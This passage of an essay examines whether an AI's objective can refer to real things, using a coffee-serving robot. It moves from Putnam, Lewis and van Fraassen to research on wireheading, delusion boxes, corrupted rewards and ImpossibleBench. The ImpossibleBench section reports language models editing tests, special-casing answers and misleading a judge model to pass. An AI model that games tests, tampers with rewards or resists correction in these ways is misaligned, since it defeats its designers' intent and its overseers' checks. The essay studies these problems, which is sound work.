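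| The robot has the coffee | robot, coffee | owner, sand | 0 |
| Nobody has anything | nothing | nothing | 0 |

After the shuffle, the objective gives 1 when "Has" is true of the robot and the sand, which happens only in the first row. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value. A simple sentence about an object has the same truth value as the reinterpreted sentence about its partner. Words such as "and" and "not" depend only on the truth of the parts they connect, while "everything" and "something" still cover the same four objects. Four objects can be arranged in 24 ways, and ten objects in more than three million. Each arrangement gives a different interpretation with the same truth values and utilities.

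The terms have to change reference together. If "Coffee" alone switched to the sand, the first row would get 0 and the second would get 1. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, doubt that anyone can build an example like Putnam's by changing the reference of a single word. They also point out that ordinary paraphrases show a mild form of the same freedom to vary what words mean without changing when the sentence is true. "The woman sold a car to the man" and "The man bought a car from the woman" are true in the same circumstances, although "sold" and "bought" mean different things.

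Because a utility function compares possible outcomes, reinterpreting its terms must preserve truth values in all of them, not just in the actual one. Putnam covered this in a later book, and Abbott and Hauser describe his example, in which the reference of "cat" varies from world to world. In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" denotes cherries. In worlds where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, it denotes cats. In all other worlds, it denotes quarks. With a similar change to "mat", the sentence "A cat is on a mat" is true in the same worlds as before.

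Putnam's original version is more ambitious, because it doesn't start with a correct interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains that Putnam starts with a theory that passes every test anyone could devise. He assumes that the theory is consistent, that we can write it in first-order logic, and that the world is infinite, as the theory implies. The completeness theorem guarantees that the theory has a model, a collection of objects of which it is true. These objects might only be numbers. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem then provides a model with as many objects as the world has. If we pair the objects in this model one-to-one with those in the world, and let each predicate apply to the partners of the objects it applied to in the model, the theory is true of the world.

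The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that most of this machinery is unnecessary. Any consistent theory is true of any world under some interpretation, provided the world has enough things in it. In the kitchen, suppose the owner has the sand and nobody has the coffee, but the robot's memory contains the sentences "The owner has coffee" and "Nobody has sand". If "coffee" stands for the sand and "sand" for the coffee, both sentences are true. Unless something rules out interpretations like this, the robot isn't mistaken, and a consistent robot could hardly ever be mistaken.

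Putnam used this result to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity, as Button (2013) stresses in *The Limits of Realism*, and didn't accept the result himself. Metaphysical realism holds that the world is independent of our descriptions of it and that even an ideal theory might be false. Putnam instead explained understanding a sentence as knowing what would verify it, so that the explanation doesn't need to mention a relation between words and things.

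### Why more axioms do not help

The shuffle preserves the truth value of every sentence in the language, so the engineer can't fix what her terms refer to by writing more sentences. If she adds an axiom about beans, the domain then includes beans, and the shuffle can move them too.

People often explain a new word by describing what it stands for. Lewis gives the example of a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other. The name then refers to whoever did those things, or to whoever comes closest. If two people fit about equally well, the name is indeterminate between them. The engineer could likewise define "coffee" as whatever the machine by the window makes when someone presses its red button. Lewis calls this local descriptivism and thinks it is largely right, but it gives new words reference only if the old ones, such as "window" and "button", already refer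 to something. Global descriptivism applies the method to the whole vocabulary at once, leaving no old words to rely on. Lewis thinks that Putnam's argument refutes global descriptivism, and that this theory is also the source of the argument's premise that only the truth of sentences matters.

The engineer might try to write down the missing connection by adding the robot's label "coffee" to the domain as a fifth object, along with the sentence "The label refers to the coffee." If the shuffle leaves the label where it is, "the coffee" stands for the sand and "refers" is true of the label and the sand, so the sentence is still true. The same happens if she writes that coffee causes the robot to use the label. Putnam says that how "causes" gets its reference is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" does. In a passage that Abbott and Hauser quote, he says that adding a causal theory of reference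 "is just adding more theory". He compares the attempt to holding up a sign with "COW" on it and then holding up another with "REFERS" or "CAUSES" on it to explain the first.

Lewis replies that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. If the correct interpretation has to satisfy some constraint $C$, it must conform to $C$ itself, whether or not it also makes a written account of $C$ true. Similarly, if a rope ties a boat to a dock, the boat stays there however anyone interprets the sentence "A rope ties the boat to the dock."

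Lewis admits that this reply won't win the debate. A sceptic can always ask how the reply's own words came to refer, and giving the same answer again begs the question. The answer might still be correct. As Lewis puts it, "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." He thinks Putnam's argument is appealing because of the idea that people decide how their words refer. If they did, any constraint on reference would be something they had said or thought, and so would be more theory. Lewis concludes that reference is not entirely up to us.

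Lewis seems right about the logic, since a connection is different from a sentence about it, and the shuffle applies only to sentences. But this shows only that a constraint could exist, and someone still has to find one.

### Natural properties and causes

Lewis's own candidate, which he adapts from G. H. Merrill, concerns the things words refer to. Most of the classes we could form are arbitrary collections, but a few reflect real similarities, and these are more eligible as referents. Lewis thinks physics discovers the most eligible properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from those. Cats and puddles are much less eligible than mass and charge, but far more eligible than a random collection. On his account, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing eligible referents and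 making our total theory true.

This rules out the shuffled kitchen because of the new "Has", which relates the robot to the sand when the owner has the coffee. Defining that relation requires first defining ordinary having and then listing who swaps with whom. "Coffee" is not the problem, because sand is an acceptable kind of thing, perhaps a better one than coffee.

Eligibility is less helpful with the rival interpretations an engineer is likely to meet. Suppose "coffee" might mean coffee or anything in the mug above a certain weight. Weight is much closer to physics than coffee is, so eligibility would favour the wrong interpretation. The requirement to make the theory true might favour the right one if the robot had many beliefs about coffee, but a one-line objective gives the robot very few. Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. He even doubts that rabbits are much more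 eligible than undetached rabbit parts, an example from W. V. Quine.

Many philosophers object to natural classes altogether. Lewis reports that Putnam called them "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and replies that anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in them. Button includes "Natural" and "Causal" among the words that metaphysicians treat as magic solutions. He admits that this view is an inclination and not yet an argument, and that he only partly turns it into one in his book.

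A causal theory explains more simply what is wrong with the shuffle. The engineer trained the robot by showing it mugs of coffee, and those mugs, not the sand, caused it to use the label. Nobody has to write this down for it to be true. Lewis agrees that a genuine causal constraint would not be more theory, and he warns causal theorists not to replace it with a mere description of the connection. But he prefers descriptions in causal terms himself, because he thinks pure causal theories fail in some cases, and this preference is why he also needs natural classes.

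The causal theory looks better than Lewis's for the coffee robot, because the engineer can more easily investigate how her robot came to use a label than rank properties by naturalness. But the robot's use of a label results from a chain of causes, and the theory needs a way to pick out which one the label refers to.

### Whose language it is

In *Putnam's Paradox*, which shares its title with Lewis's essay, van Fraassen (1997) argues that we need neither natural classes nor any other kind of glue between words and the world. Putnam tells his readers to pick a model and map it onto the world, as if this were easy. Van Fraassen compares this with putting coordinates on a perfect geometric sphere. Many suitable functions exist, but nobody can choose one, because nothing distinguishes any point as the North Pole. We can put coordinates on the Earth because we have other ways of identifying a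 spot on it.

He then poses a dilemma. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify an interpretation that assigns words to them. If we can describe them, we can also tell which interpretations are wrong. For example, an interpretation on which "coffee" stands for sand is wrong because "coffee" stands for coffee.

Van Fraassen calls sentences such as "'Cat' denotes cats" pragmatic tautologies. English might have developed differently, so what the sentence expresses could have been false, but a speaker of English can't coherently deny it. He argues that Putnam mistakenly equated truth with truth under some interpretation. When we call a sentence in our own language true, we don't mean that some interpretation would make it true. In *Van Fraassen's Dissolution of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument*, Frisch (1999) argues that this reply fails as it stands but suggests what form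 a successful one might take.

Even if van Fraassen's argument works for English, it doesn't work for the robot, because he restricts it to the language we are using. Anthropologists who had only recordings of an unknown language could not arrive at a unique translation, and he thinks this is too obvious to need a theorem. He also imagines Piet, a Dutch speaker learning English, who asks in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for cats. Piet has to investigate to find the answer.

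If the engineer writes the comment "coffee means coffee" in her code, she states a tautology in her own language. The comment doesn't settle whether the robot's variable stands for coffee, which is a question like Piet's. She has more evidence than the anthropologists, because she can watch the robot work and take it apart.

### What the running robot settles

Light from the mug enters the robot's camera, a program processes the image and puts a 1 or a 0 in a register, and the motors respond. None of this depends on how anyone interprets the program. Even if calling the register's voltage a 1 is already an interpretation, we could describe everything the robot does in terms of voltages and movements.

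The shuffle changed what every term stood for, but it didn't change the utility of any outcome. It may raise a serious problem about reference, but it makes no practical difference to the owner, because a robot that successfully maximises $U$ will bring him his coffee under either interpretation.

The practical problem arises when nothing specifies which real situations the outcomes themselves stand for. Suppose the engineer writes only a table that gives 1 to state 1 and 0 to states 2, 3 and 4. The table doesn't determine whether state 1 is the one in which the owner has coffee or the one in which he has sand, so it doesn't determine which of these outcomes gets the 1. Adding a transition function narrows the possibilities only if "action" and "leads to" already have their ordinary meanings.

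A running robot removes this freedom. Its camera and program put it in state 1 in some situations and not in others, and the engineer can find out which by showing it different mugs. If $x$ is the complete physical situation, including the robot's own condition, the robot produces a number $f(x)$, and reinterpreting the code cannot change $f$. This is the kind of constraint Lewis wanted, because an interpretation has to fit the robot itself and not just a description of it.

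Putnam's argument shows that something outside a formula must help fix what its terms refer to. In a working robot, the machine does some of this, so the argument doesn't show that the robot's objective could mean anything at all. But $f$ determines only which number appears when, not what the number is about or when it is a mistake. This is true even if we leave aside Saul Kripke's question of what makes a pattern of past use count as following one rule rather than another.

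### The cup, the light and the register

When the robot is working well, a 1 in the register goes along with coffee in the mug and with light at the camera of the sort that coffee reflects. "Coffee" could stand for the drink, for that kind of light, or for the state of the register. The three interpretations disagree about when the robot has made a mistake:

| Situation | Number | If "coffee" means the drink | If it means the light | If it means the register's state |
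|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in the mug | 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| Cola that looks like coffee | 1 | mistaken | correct | correct |
| Coffee in the mug, but a memory fault | 0 | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

The robot does the same thing in each situation whichever interpretation is correct, so we could not choose between them even with a complete record of its inputs, outputs and movements. If "coffee" means the register's state, the objective has determinate content, but the number can never be wrong, whatever happens outside the register.

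A causal theory doesn't determine whether a term refers to the drink, the light or the register, because all three are links in the same causal chain. Lewis shows how easily such a theory can pick out a near cause, using Putnam's case of a brain in a vat whose experiences all come from a computer. On a causal theory, the brain's word "Vienna" refers to the part of the computer program that causes it to use the word, so its thought "I am in Vienna" may be true even though the brain has never been near the city.

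People don't normally take the word "coffee" to refer to light. Reynolds argues in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference* that supporters of causal theories should adopt direct realism, the view that we perceive objects themselves and not some inner intermediary. On that view, a person who sees coffee perceives the drink itself, and the light is only the means. It's not obvious that an engineer can apply this to a camera. She would need a reason to say that the robot sees the mug and not the image, which raises much the same question as why "coffee" refers to the drink and not to light.

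Appealing to naturalness could make the problem worse. The light patterns that set off the detector are probably a miscellaneous collection, so the drink is a more natural referent than they are. But a voltage above a threshold is much easier to define in the terms of physics than coffee is, and by that standard the register is a more natural referent than the drink.

Descriptions help more here than they did against the shuffle, provided that some other words already refer to things in the kitchen. If "owner" refers to the owner and "drinks" to drinking, then "The owner drinks coffee" is true of the drink and false of a voltage. But the robot detects its owner and his drinking through the same camera. If "owner" refers to one pattern of light and "drinks" to a change in the patterns, the sentence could be true of light as well. All the terms would then refer to the robot's inputs instead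 of things in the kitchen. As with the shuffle, the terms change reference together, so adding more sentences won't correct them. The description also wouldn't distinguish coffee from cola.

There might be a better reason to choose the drink as the referent. Even after giving up metaphysical realism, Putnam still used the relation between words and things to help explain how speakers deal with their surroundings and achieve their goals. If the owner keeps getting coffee, we have to mention the coffee to explain why, because the same light could come from a photograph, and then he would get none. This is a good argument if success means that the owner gets his drink, but if it means getting a 1 in the register, the light and the register explain it just as well. So the argument depends on first deciding what the robot is for. Theories of representation for neural networks face a similar choice.

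Training in simulation makes the choice harder. Suppose the engineer trains the robot entirely in a simulated kitchen before moving it to a real one. Until the move, no coffee has caused the robot to use the label, and Lewis's treatment of the brain in the vat suggests that "coffee" refers to part of the simulator. The robot then brings the owner its first real mug of coffee and registers a 1. If the word still refers to part of the simulator, the robot has made a mistake, although the owner has what he wanted. After a thousand real mugs, both the simulator and real coffee have caused the robot to use the label, and it isn't clear when, if ever, the label would have started to refer to coffee.

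## Objectives defined on observations

The engineer could avoid choosing between the drink, the light and the register by writing an objective that is explicitly about a signal, such as collecting as many 1s as possible from the robot's cup sensor. This is the most direct way to tie an objective to the world, because the machine receives the signal and doesn't have to infer it. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, with a program computing the reward from sensor readings or test results. But the owner wants coffee, and this objective doesn't include it.

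### AIXI's reward channel

The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as an optimal agent for any computable environment, including one it knows nothing about. At each step $t$, AIXI takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses about the environment are programs that predict percepts from actions. A program $\nu$ starts with a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then updates the weights as percepts arrive. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the full formula. In simpler notation, AIXI follows the policy $\pi$ that maximises

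$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, E^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\right]$$

where $w_\nu$ is the current weight of $\nu$ and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the sense in which this is optimal. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward when we average over all computable environments with AIXI's initial weights. Nobody can build AIXI, because it isn't computable, but it shows what unlimited reasoning would do with an objective about a reward signal.

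The programs can differ internally in any way. One might simulate a kitchen with people and mugs, another a circuit board, and a third might contain nothing that resembles either. An objective about coffee would require a method for finding coffee inside an arbitrary program, and nobody has one. An objective about reward avoids this problem because every program has to output its predicted rewards in the same format. In every program, $r_k$ stands for the number that will arrive on the reward channel at step $k$.

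This makes the content of AIXI's objective comparatively determinate, though not completely so in a physical machine. The mathematics takes the channel as given, so someone still has to say whether it is the wire from the sensor, the register at the end of the wire, or the place in memory where a program adds up the rewards.

It also means the objective is about the signal, not what usually causes it. Suppose the robot reasons like AIXI and has only two hypotheses left. The first is that the reward is 1 whenever there is coffee on the tray. The second is that the reward is 1 whenever the sensor's wire carries five volts, which happens when there is coffee on the tray but would also happen if the robot connected a battery to the wire. As long as the robot only serves coffee, both hypotheses predict the same rewards.

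Let the probability of the coffee hypothesis be 0.9 and that of the voltage hypothesis 0.1. Suppose that 100 steps remain, that the robot manages to have coffee on the tray in 80% of them, and that there is no discounting. If it just serves coffee, it expects a total reward of 80. If it spends the first step trying the battery, it expects

$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times (0 + 99 \times 0.8) = 81.28$$

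The robot therefore tries the battery, although it is 90% sure of getting nothing. If it gets a 1, it has refuted the coffee hypothesis about the wire and has no further reason to serve coffee. The robot has understood its objective correctly, because the objective was about the wire.

### Concepts as measuring procedures

The objective could still be about coffee if "there is coffee on the tray" just means that the sensor outputs 1. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a general view of this kind in 1927. He held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the procedure we use to measure it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009).

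Bridgman had a practical reason to think about this, because his laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All existing gauges failed at such pressures, so he had to work out how to measure them. He was also impressed by Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. A procedure for judging whether two events in the same place are simultaneous doesn't cover events that are far apart, so Einstein supplied another, in which an observer at the midpoint checks whether light from both events arrives together.

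Bridgman's main example was length. We can measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to a star takes a much longer chain of reasoning. Bridgman thought these were, strictly speaking, different concepts. He allowed scientists to call them all "length" for practical convenience, if the procedures gave the same results wherever more than one applied.

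Suppose the robot's cup sensor responds to weight, and the engineer adds a second sensor that responds to heat.

| On the tray | Weight sensor | Heat sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Mug of hot coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Empty mug | 0 | 0 |
| Mug of sand | 1 | 0 |
| Small lit candle | 0 | 1 |

For Bridgman, the engineer has two concepts, which agree as long as the tray holds only hot coffee or an empty mug. Once a mug of sand is on the tray, he could advise her to stop using one name for both concepts, but he couldn't say the weight sensor was wrong, because if "full cup" means whatever makes that sensor output 1, the mug of sand is a full cup.

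This is a serious objection to operationalism, since scientists often discover that a measuring procedure is inaccurate. A metal ruler expands when it gets hot. If length were whatever the ruler gives, a table would get shorter in hot weather, and nobody could correct the ruler. An operationalist can allow for careless measurements and can make the ruler's temperature part of the procedure. But the usual reason for specifying the temperature is that hot rulers give the wrong length, which assumes that the table has a length that doesn't depend on the measuring procedure.

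PhilPapers reports that most philosophers now reject operationalism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Bridgman intended a precise theory of meaning. Even the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose field took up the idea, wrote in chapter 28 of *Cumulative Record* that Bridgman's claim that a concept is synonymous with a set of operations "cannot be taken literally".

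Even if operationalism is a bad account of science, the engineer could still adopt it for her robot by stipulation and accept that the sensor could then never be wrong. But she would face a problem that Bridgman didn't, because the robot chooses its actions to get high readings, whereas a physicist who measures a table usually doesn't mind what the answer is. If high readings are easier to get without coffee than with it, the robot will tend to get them without coffee.

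### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could alter their own inputs. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau imagine a device, the delusion box, that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends the box a program $d_t$ along with its ordinary action. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The box initially passes everything through unchanged.

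Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future. The reinforcement learner values reward, which is part of its observation, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever. If $\bar{r}$ is the average reward it expects without using the box, they show that it will do this when its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2 - \bar{r})$, and possibly at lower probabilities. With $\bar{r} = 0.8$, the threshold is about 0.83. They assume the worst case for using the box: if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing, and ignoring it earns the full reward at every step. The robot with the battery needed a probability of only 0.1 because it could find out in a single step whether the trick worked.

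The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations indicate that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It programs the box to output the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. If that series has two observations and really achieving the goal would take ten steps, the agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above $2^{2-10}$, or 1 in 256, to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next input, so it has the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. Both agents stop observing the world when they use the box this way, whereas the reinforcement learner needs to replace only its reward and can still observe everything else.

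Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and a box that produces whatever the agent chooses gives it no information about what lies behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already has the correct model of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Most of their claims are informal arguments rather than theorems.

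They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so an agent with a delusion box can now lose its maximum reward. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code, because it gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays unchanged. A coffee robot of this kind would still pay attention to its owner, but mainly in case he tried to switch it off or repair it.

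"Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for the reinforcement learner's behaviour, because the agent may have no false beliefs about what it has done. The knowledge-seeking agent favours contact with the world, even though its utility also depends entirely on its history of actions and observations. An objective on observations can therefore favour such contact, provided that the agent can't manufacture the observations it values. Ring and Orseau suggest that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The robot's owner might disagree, since the robot could probably learn more by doing something else with his coffee than by serving it.

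### Corrupted rewards

A reward signal can mislead a learner even if nobody tampers with it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, combined tampering, faulty sensors and badly written reward functions in one model, the corrupt reward MDP. It adds a corruption function $C$ to an ordinary MDP with a true reward function $\dot{R}$. In state $s$, the agent observes the reward

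$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

and never observes $\dot{R}(s)$ itself. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The corruption function then turns any true reward in the shower into 1. To measure how well an agent does, Everitt and colleagues use regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew all the facts from the start.

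Everitt and colleagues can describe a reward signal as corrupt only because they add a second reward function, $\dot{R}$, which represents what the designer intended. They can then judge the signal against $\dot{R}$, but they assume that $\dot{R}$ has determinate content.

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true reward function might go with any corruption function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Two possible worlds are enough to see why:

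| Drink served | True reward in world A | True reward in world B | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sand | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In world A the sensor is wrong about sand, and in world B it is wrong about coffee. The robot receives the same signals in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it serves coffee a fraction $p$ of the time, it earns an average true reward of $p$ in world A and $1 - p$ in world B. At least one of these is no more than 0.5, while a robot that knew which world it was in would earn 1. The general proof also pairs each world with one in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. This is a little like Putnam's shuffle, except that here the best action differs between the two worlds.

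The engineer might know that at most two states are corrupt and that many states have a high true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that this knowledge may not help, even if the agent treats the observed reward as evidence of the true one. After visiting every state, the agent settles on one, but the same observed rewards could come from a world in which that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward of all. If ten states might be corrupt, the agent's long-run regret in that world is 0.9 per step.

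The agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it cannot check what it learns against information from other states. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask its owner about serving sand without serving any. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward function if it can reach every state, no more than $q$ states are corrupt, and it can learn about each state's reward either from a state that the designers have made safe or from more than $2q$ different states.

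Suppose at most one room in the house distorts what the robot hears. The robot asks about the reward for sand from three different rooms and hears 0, 0 and 1. The true reward must be 0, because if it were 1, two rooms would have distorted the answer. Everitt and colleagues think stories and careful human evaluations in a laboratory could both meet their condition. People can tell stories about any situation almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because an action mostly tells the robot about states the supervisor can easily reach.

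Decoupled feedback works only if corruption is limited, and in this theorem corruption depends on where the robot is when it asks, not on what it asks about. If the owner can't tell sand from coffee, he will give the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote will be wrong too. Without a limit on corruption, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where all the answers are wrong in a consistent way.

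A later paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), proves a related result for feedback on actions. If tampering adds the same amount to the feedback no matter which action the agent asks about, the learned difference in value between two actions still converges to the correct one. For example, if the true feedback is 1 for serving coffee and 0 for serving sand, and tampering adds 5 to both, the difference is still 1. Tampering that raised only the feedback for sand would change the difference.

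Everitt and colleagues also propose a method that needs no extra feedback. An agent that explores every state and then picks at random among those with high observed reward will probably avoid the corrupt ones, as long as they are rare. If no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The method is useful when sand is one odd case among thousands, but not when the sensor's errors are widespread.

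### Grounding in actions and observations

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish two objectives that are easy to confuse:

$$\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k} \gamma^k \tilde{R}_t(h_k)$$

The sum on the left adds up the reward signals that the agent will receive. The one on the right takes the actions and observations that the agent predicts up to each step, $h_k$, and evaluates them with the reward function that the agent has now, $\tilde{R}_t$. Suppose the coffee robot's reward function examines camera images for a mug of coffee. The two objectives then give these values to four plans:

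| Plan | Future reward signals | Present function applied to predicted images |
|---|---|---|
| Serve coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Connect a battery to the reward wire | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite the reward function so that it always outputs 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hold a photograph of coffee in front of the camera | 1 | 1 |

A robot that evaluates predicted images has no motive to use the battery, because it can foresee that its camera would show an empty tray. It still has a motive to use the photograph, because its objective now refers to the image, which comes one step before the reward signal in the causal chain, and not to the coffee itself. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends going further and assigning utility to states of the environment that the agent infers.

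Everitt and Hutter also worry that a clever agent might build itself new cameras and arms, use them to do as it likes, and send reassuring images to the old camera that its reward function depends on. Their answer is action-observation grounding, which restricts the agent's search rather than its objective. The agent searches only over policies that take inputs from its original sensors and produce actions through its original motors, so it never considers a plan that runs on a different set of sensors and motors.

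This holds by definition for the idealised agents in their report, but Everitt and Hutter consider how to guarantee it in a real machine an open question. They also acknowledge that it solves only part of the problem, since an agent can use its original motors to interfere with its original sensors. The robot can hold up the photograph with the arm it already has, and could presumably use that arm to build a second robot, so the restriction may exclude less than it appears to.

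### Passing the tests

Programmers test code by running it on examples and checking the results against expected answers. A test of a function that identifies prime numbers might check that it returns "true" for 7. Developers of language models use such tests to score the models' code and often to reward the models in training. The test result is a signal like the cup sensor's output, and the written task description defines what the code is supposed to do. A program that fits the description usually passes the tests too, so a pass doesn't show whether the model was following the description or the tests.

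*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests so that they contradict the description. In the prime number example, the altered test requires the function to return "false" for 7, even though 7 is prime. A model can pass by adding a line for that case, but then its program no longer matches the description. Zhong and colleagues call the proportion of altered tasks that a model passes its cheating rate, which should ideally be 0%.

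The researchers took 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which are based on real faults in large software projects. Each task has two altered versions. In the one-off version, one expected answer is wrong, and in the conflicting version, the tests require two incompatible answers. A language model wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original correct solution could pass. In the main experiments, they instructed the models not to edit the tests and to stop and explain if a test was faulty. The models could still edit the test files, and they had up to ten attempts.

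Zhong and colleagues tested eight models, all released in 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that counted how many times the test had called them and returned a different answer the second time, or created a value that counted as equal to any text.

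These models' behaviour seems to depend heavily on whether someone has told them what to do when the test and the description disagree, so it is too soon to conclude that their goal is to pass tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers replaced loose instructions with strict ones. The loosest instructions made the impossible request to follow the description and pass all the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers left out the request to pass. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the models hand a faulty task to a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Because the experiment used finished models, it can't show how far rewards for passing tests in training caused the cheating.

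Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing. The reward would still depend on passing, but a model that can't see the tests must rely mostly on the description. Hiding the tests also made the models do worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their performance but left them free to write special cases. Hiding the tests may not protect the rest of the scoring program. Zhong and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models such as o3 had tampered with the function that tells the time to trick the program that scored them.

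Developers can also have a second language model read the code and judge it. The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cases of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the model checking the code accepted the explanation. If that verdict had been the reward, the code would have received as much reward as a correct program.

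## Objectives defined on hidden states of a world model

A coffee robot that scores plans by the camera images it expects to receive has an incentive to hold a photograph of coffee in front of its camera. The engineer could remove that incentive by having the robot score the predicted contents of the mug instead. If the robot's world model represents the mug, the photograph and the image separately, it will predict that the photograph changes the image but leaves the mug empty, and the plan will score 0. The contents of the mug are a latent variable, a quantity that the robot infers and never observes directly. But the engineer has to specify which variable in the world model represents those contents, and the robot may have learned that model by itself.

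### Utility over an inferred model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed this kind of objective as a cure for self-delusion, which is what most of Ring and Orseau's agents choose when they have a delusion box. His agent works in two steps. It first looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}$$

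Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would have produced those observations in response to those actions, and $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs have an advantage. The chosen program has internal states, and many sequences of states, $z$, may be compatible with the history. The agent then averages utility over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

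Suppose the coffee robot's model gives a probability of 0.9 that the mug holds coffee and 0.1 that it holds cola. If coffee is worth 1 and cola 0, the utility is 0.9. Because the history includes the robot's actions as well as its observations, the model can give coffee a low probability if the camera shows coffee just after the robot's arm has raised a photograph.

Hibbard illustrates the idea with a toy world of three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either 0 or 1. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if the previous values of $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they matched, except that 1% of the time this result is flipped. The agent normally observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it sets a switch to the same value as $r$. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it observes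 with any values it chooses.

An agent that leaves its view alone always knows $r$, because $r$ is the last value of $s$ it saw. If it replaces its view, it has to calculate $r$ from memory, and the random changes accumulate. After about 70 steps, its guess would be right only 72% of the time, and eventually it would do no better than a coin flip, so it has a reason to keep watching the world. In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to predict a variable it normally sees, and it averages 0.875 by watching and 0.5 by deluding itself.

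The agent in these examples keeps watching because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to. A coffee robot in that world might cover its camera, but that would be harmless if its model was right, since its utility would still depend on the mug. Hibbard also proves that his agent would not rewrite its own utility function, assuming that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program and that it changes itself only for a strict gain. He acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents would avoid self-delusion.

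### What the designer has to know already

The agent needs a utility function from its first step, before it has learned a model. Hibbard distinguishes three cases according to what the designer knows about the environment:

1. She knows it completely, as in chess. She can write the model in advance and define utility on its variables.
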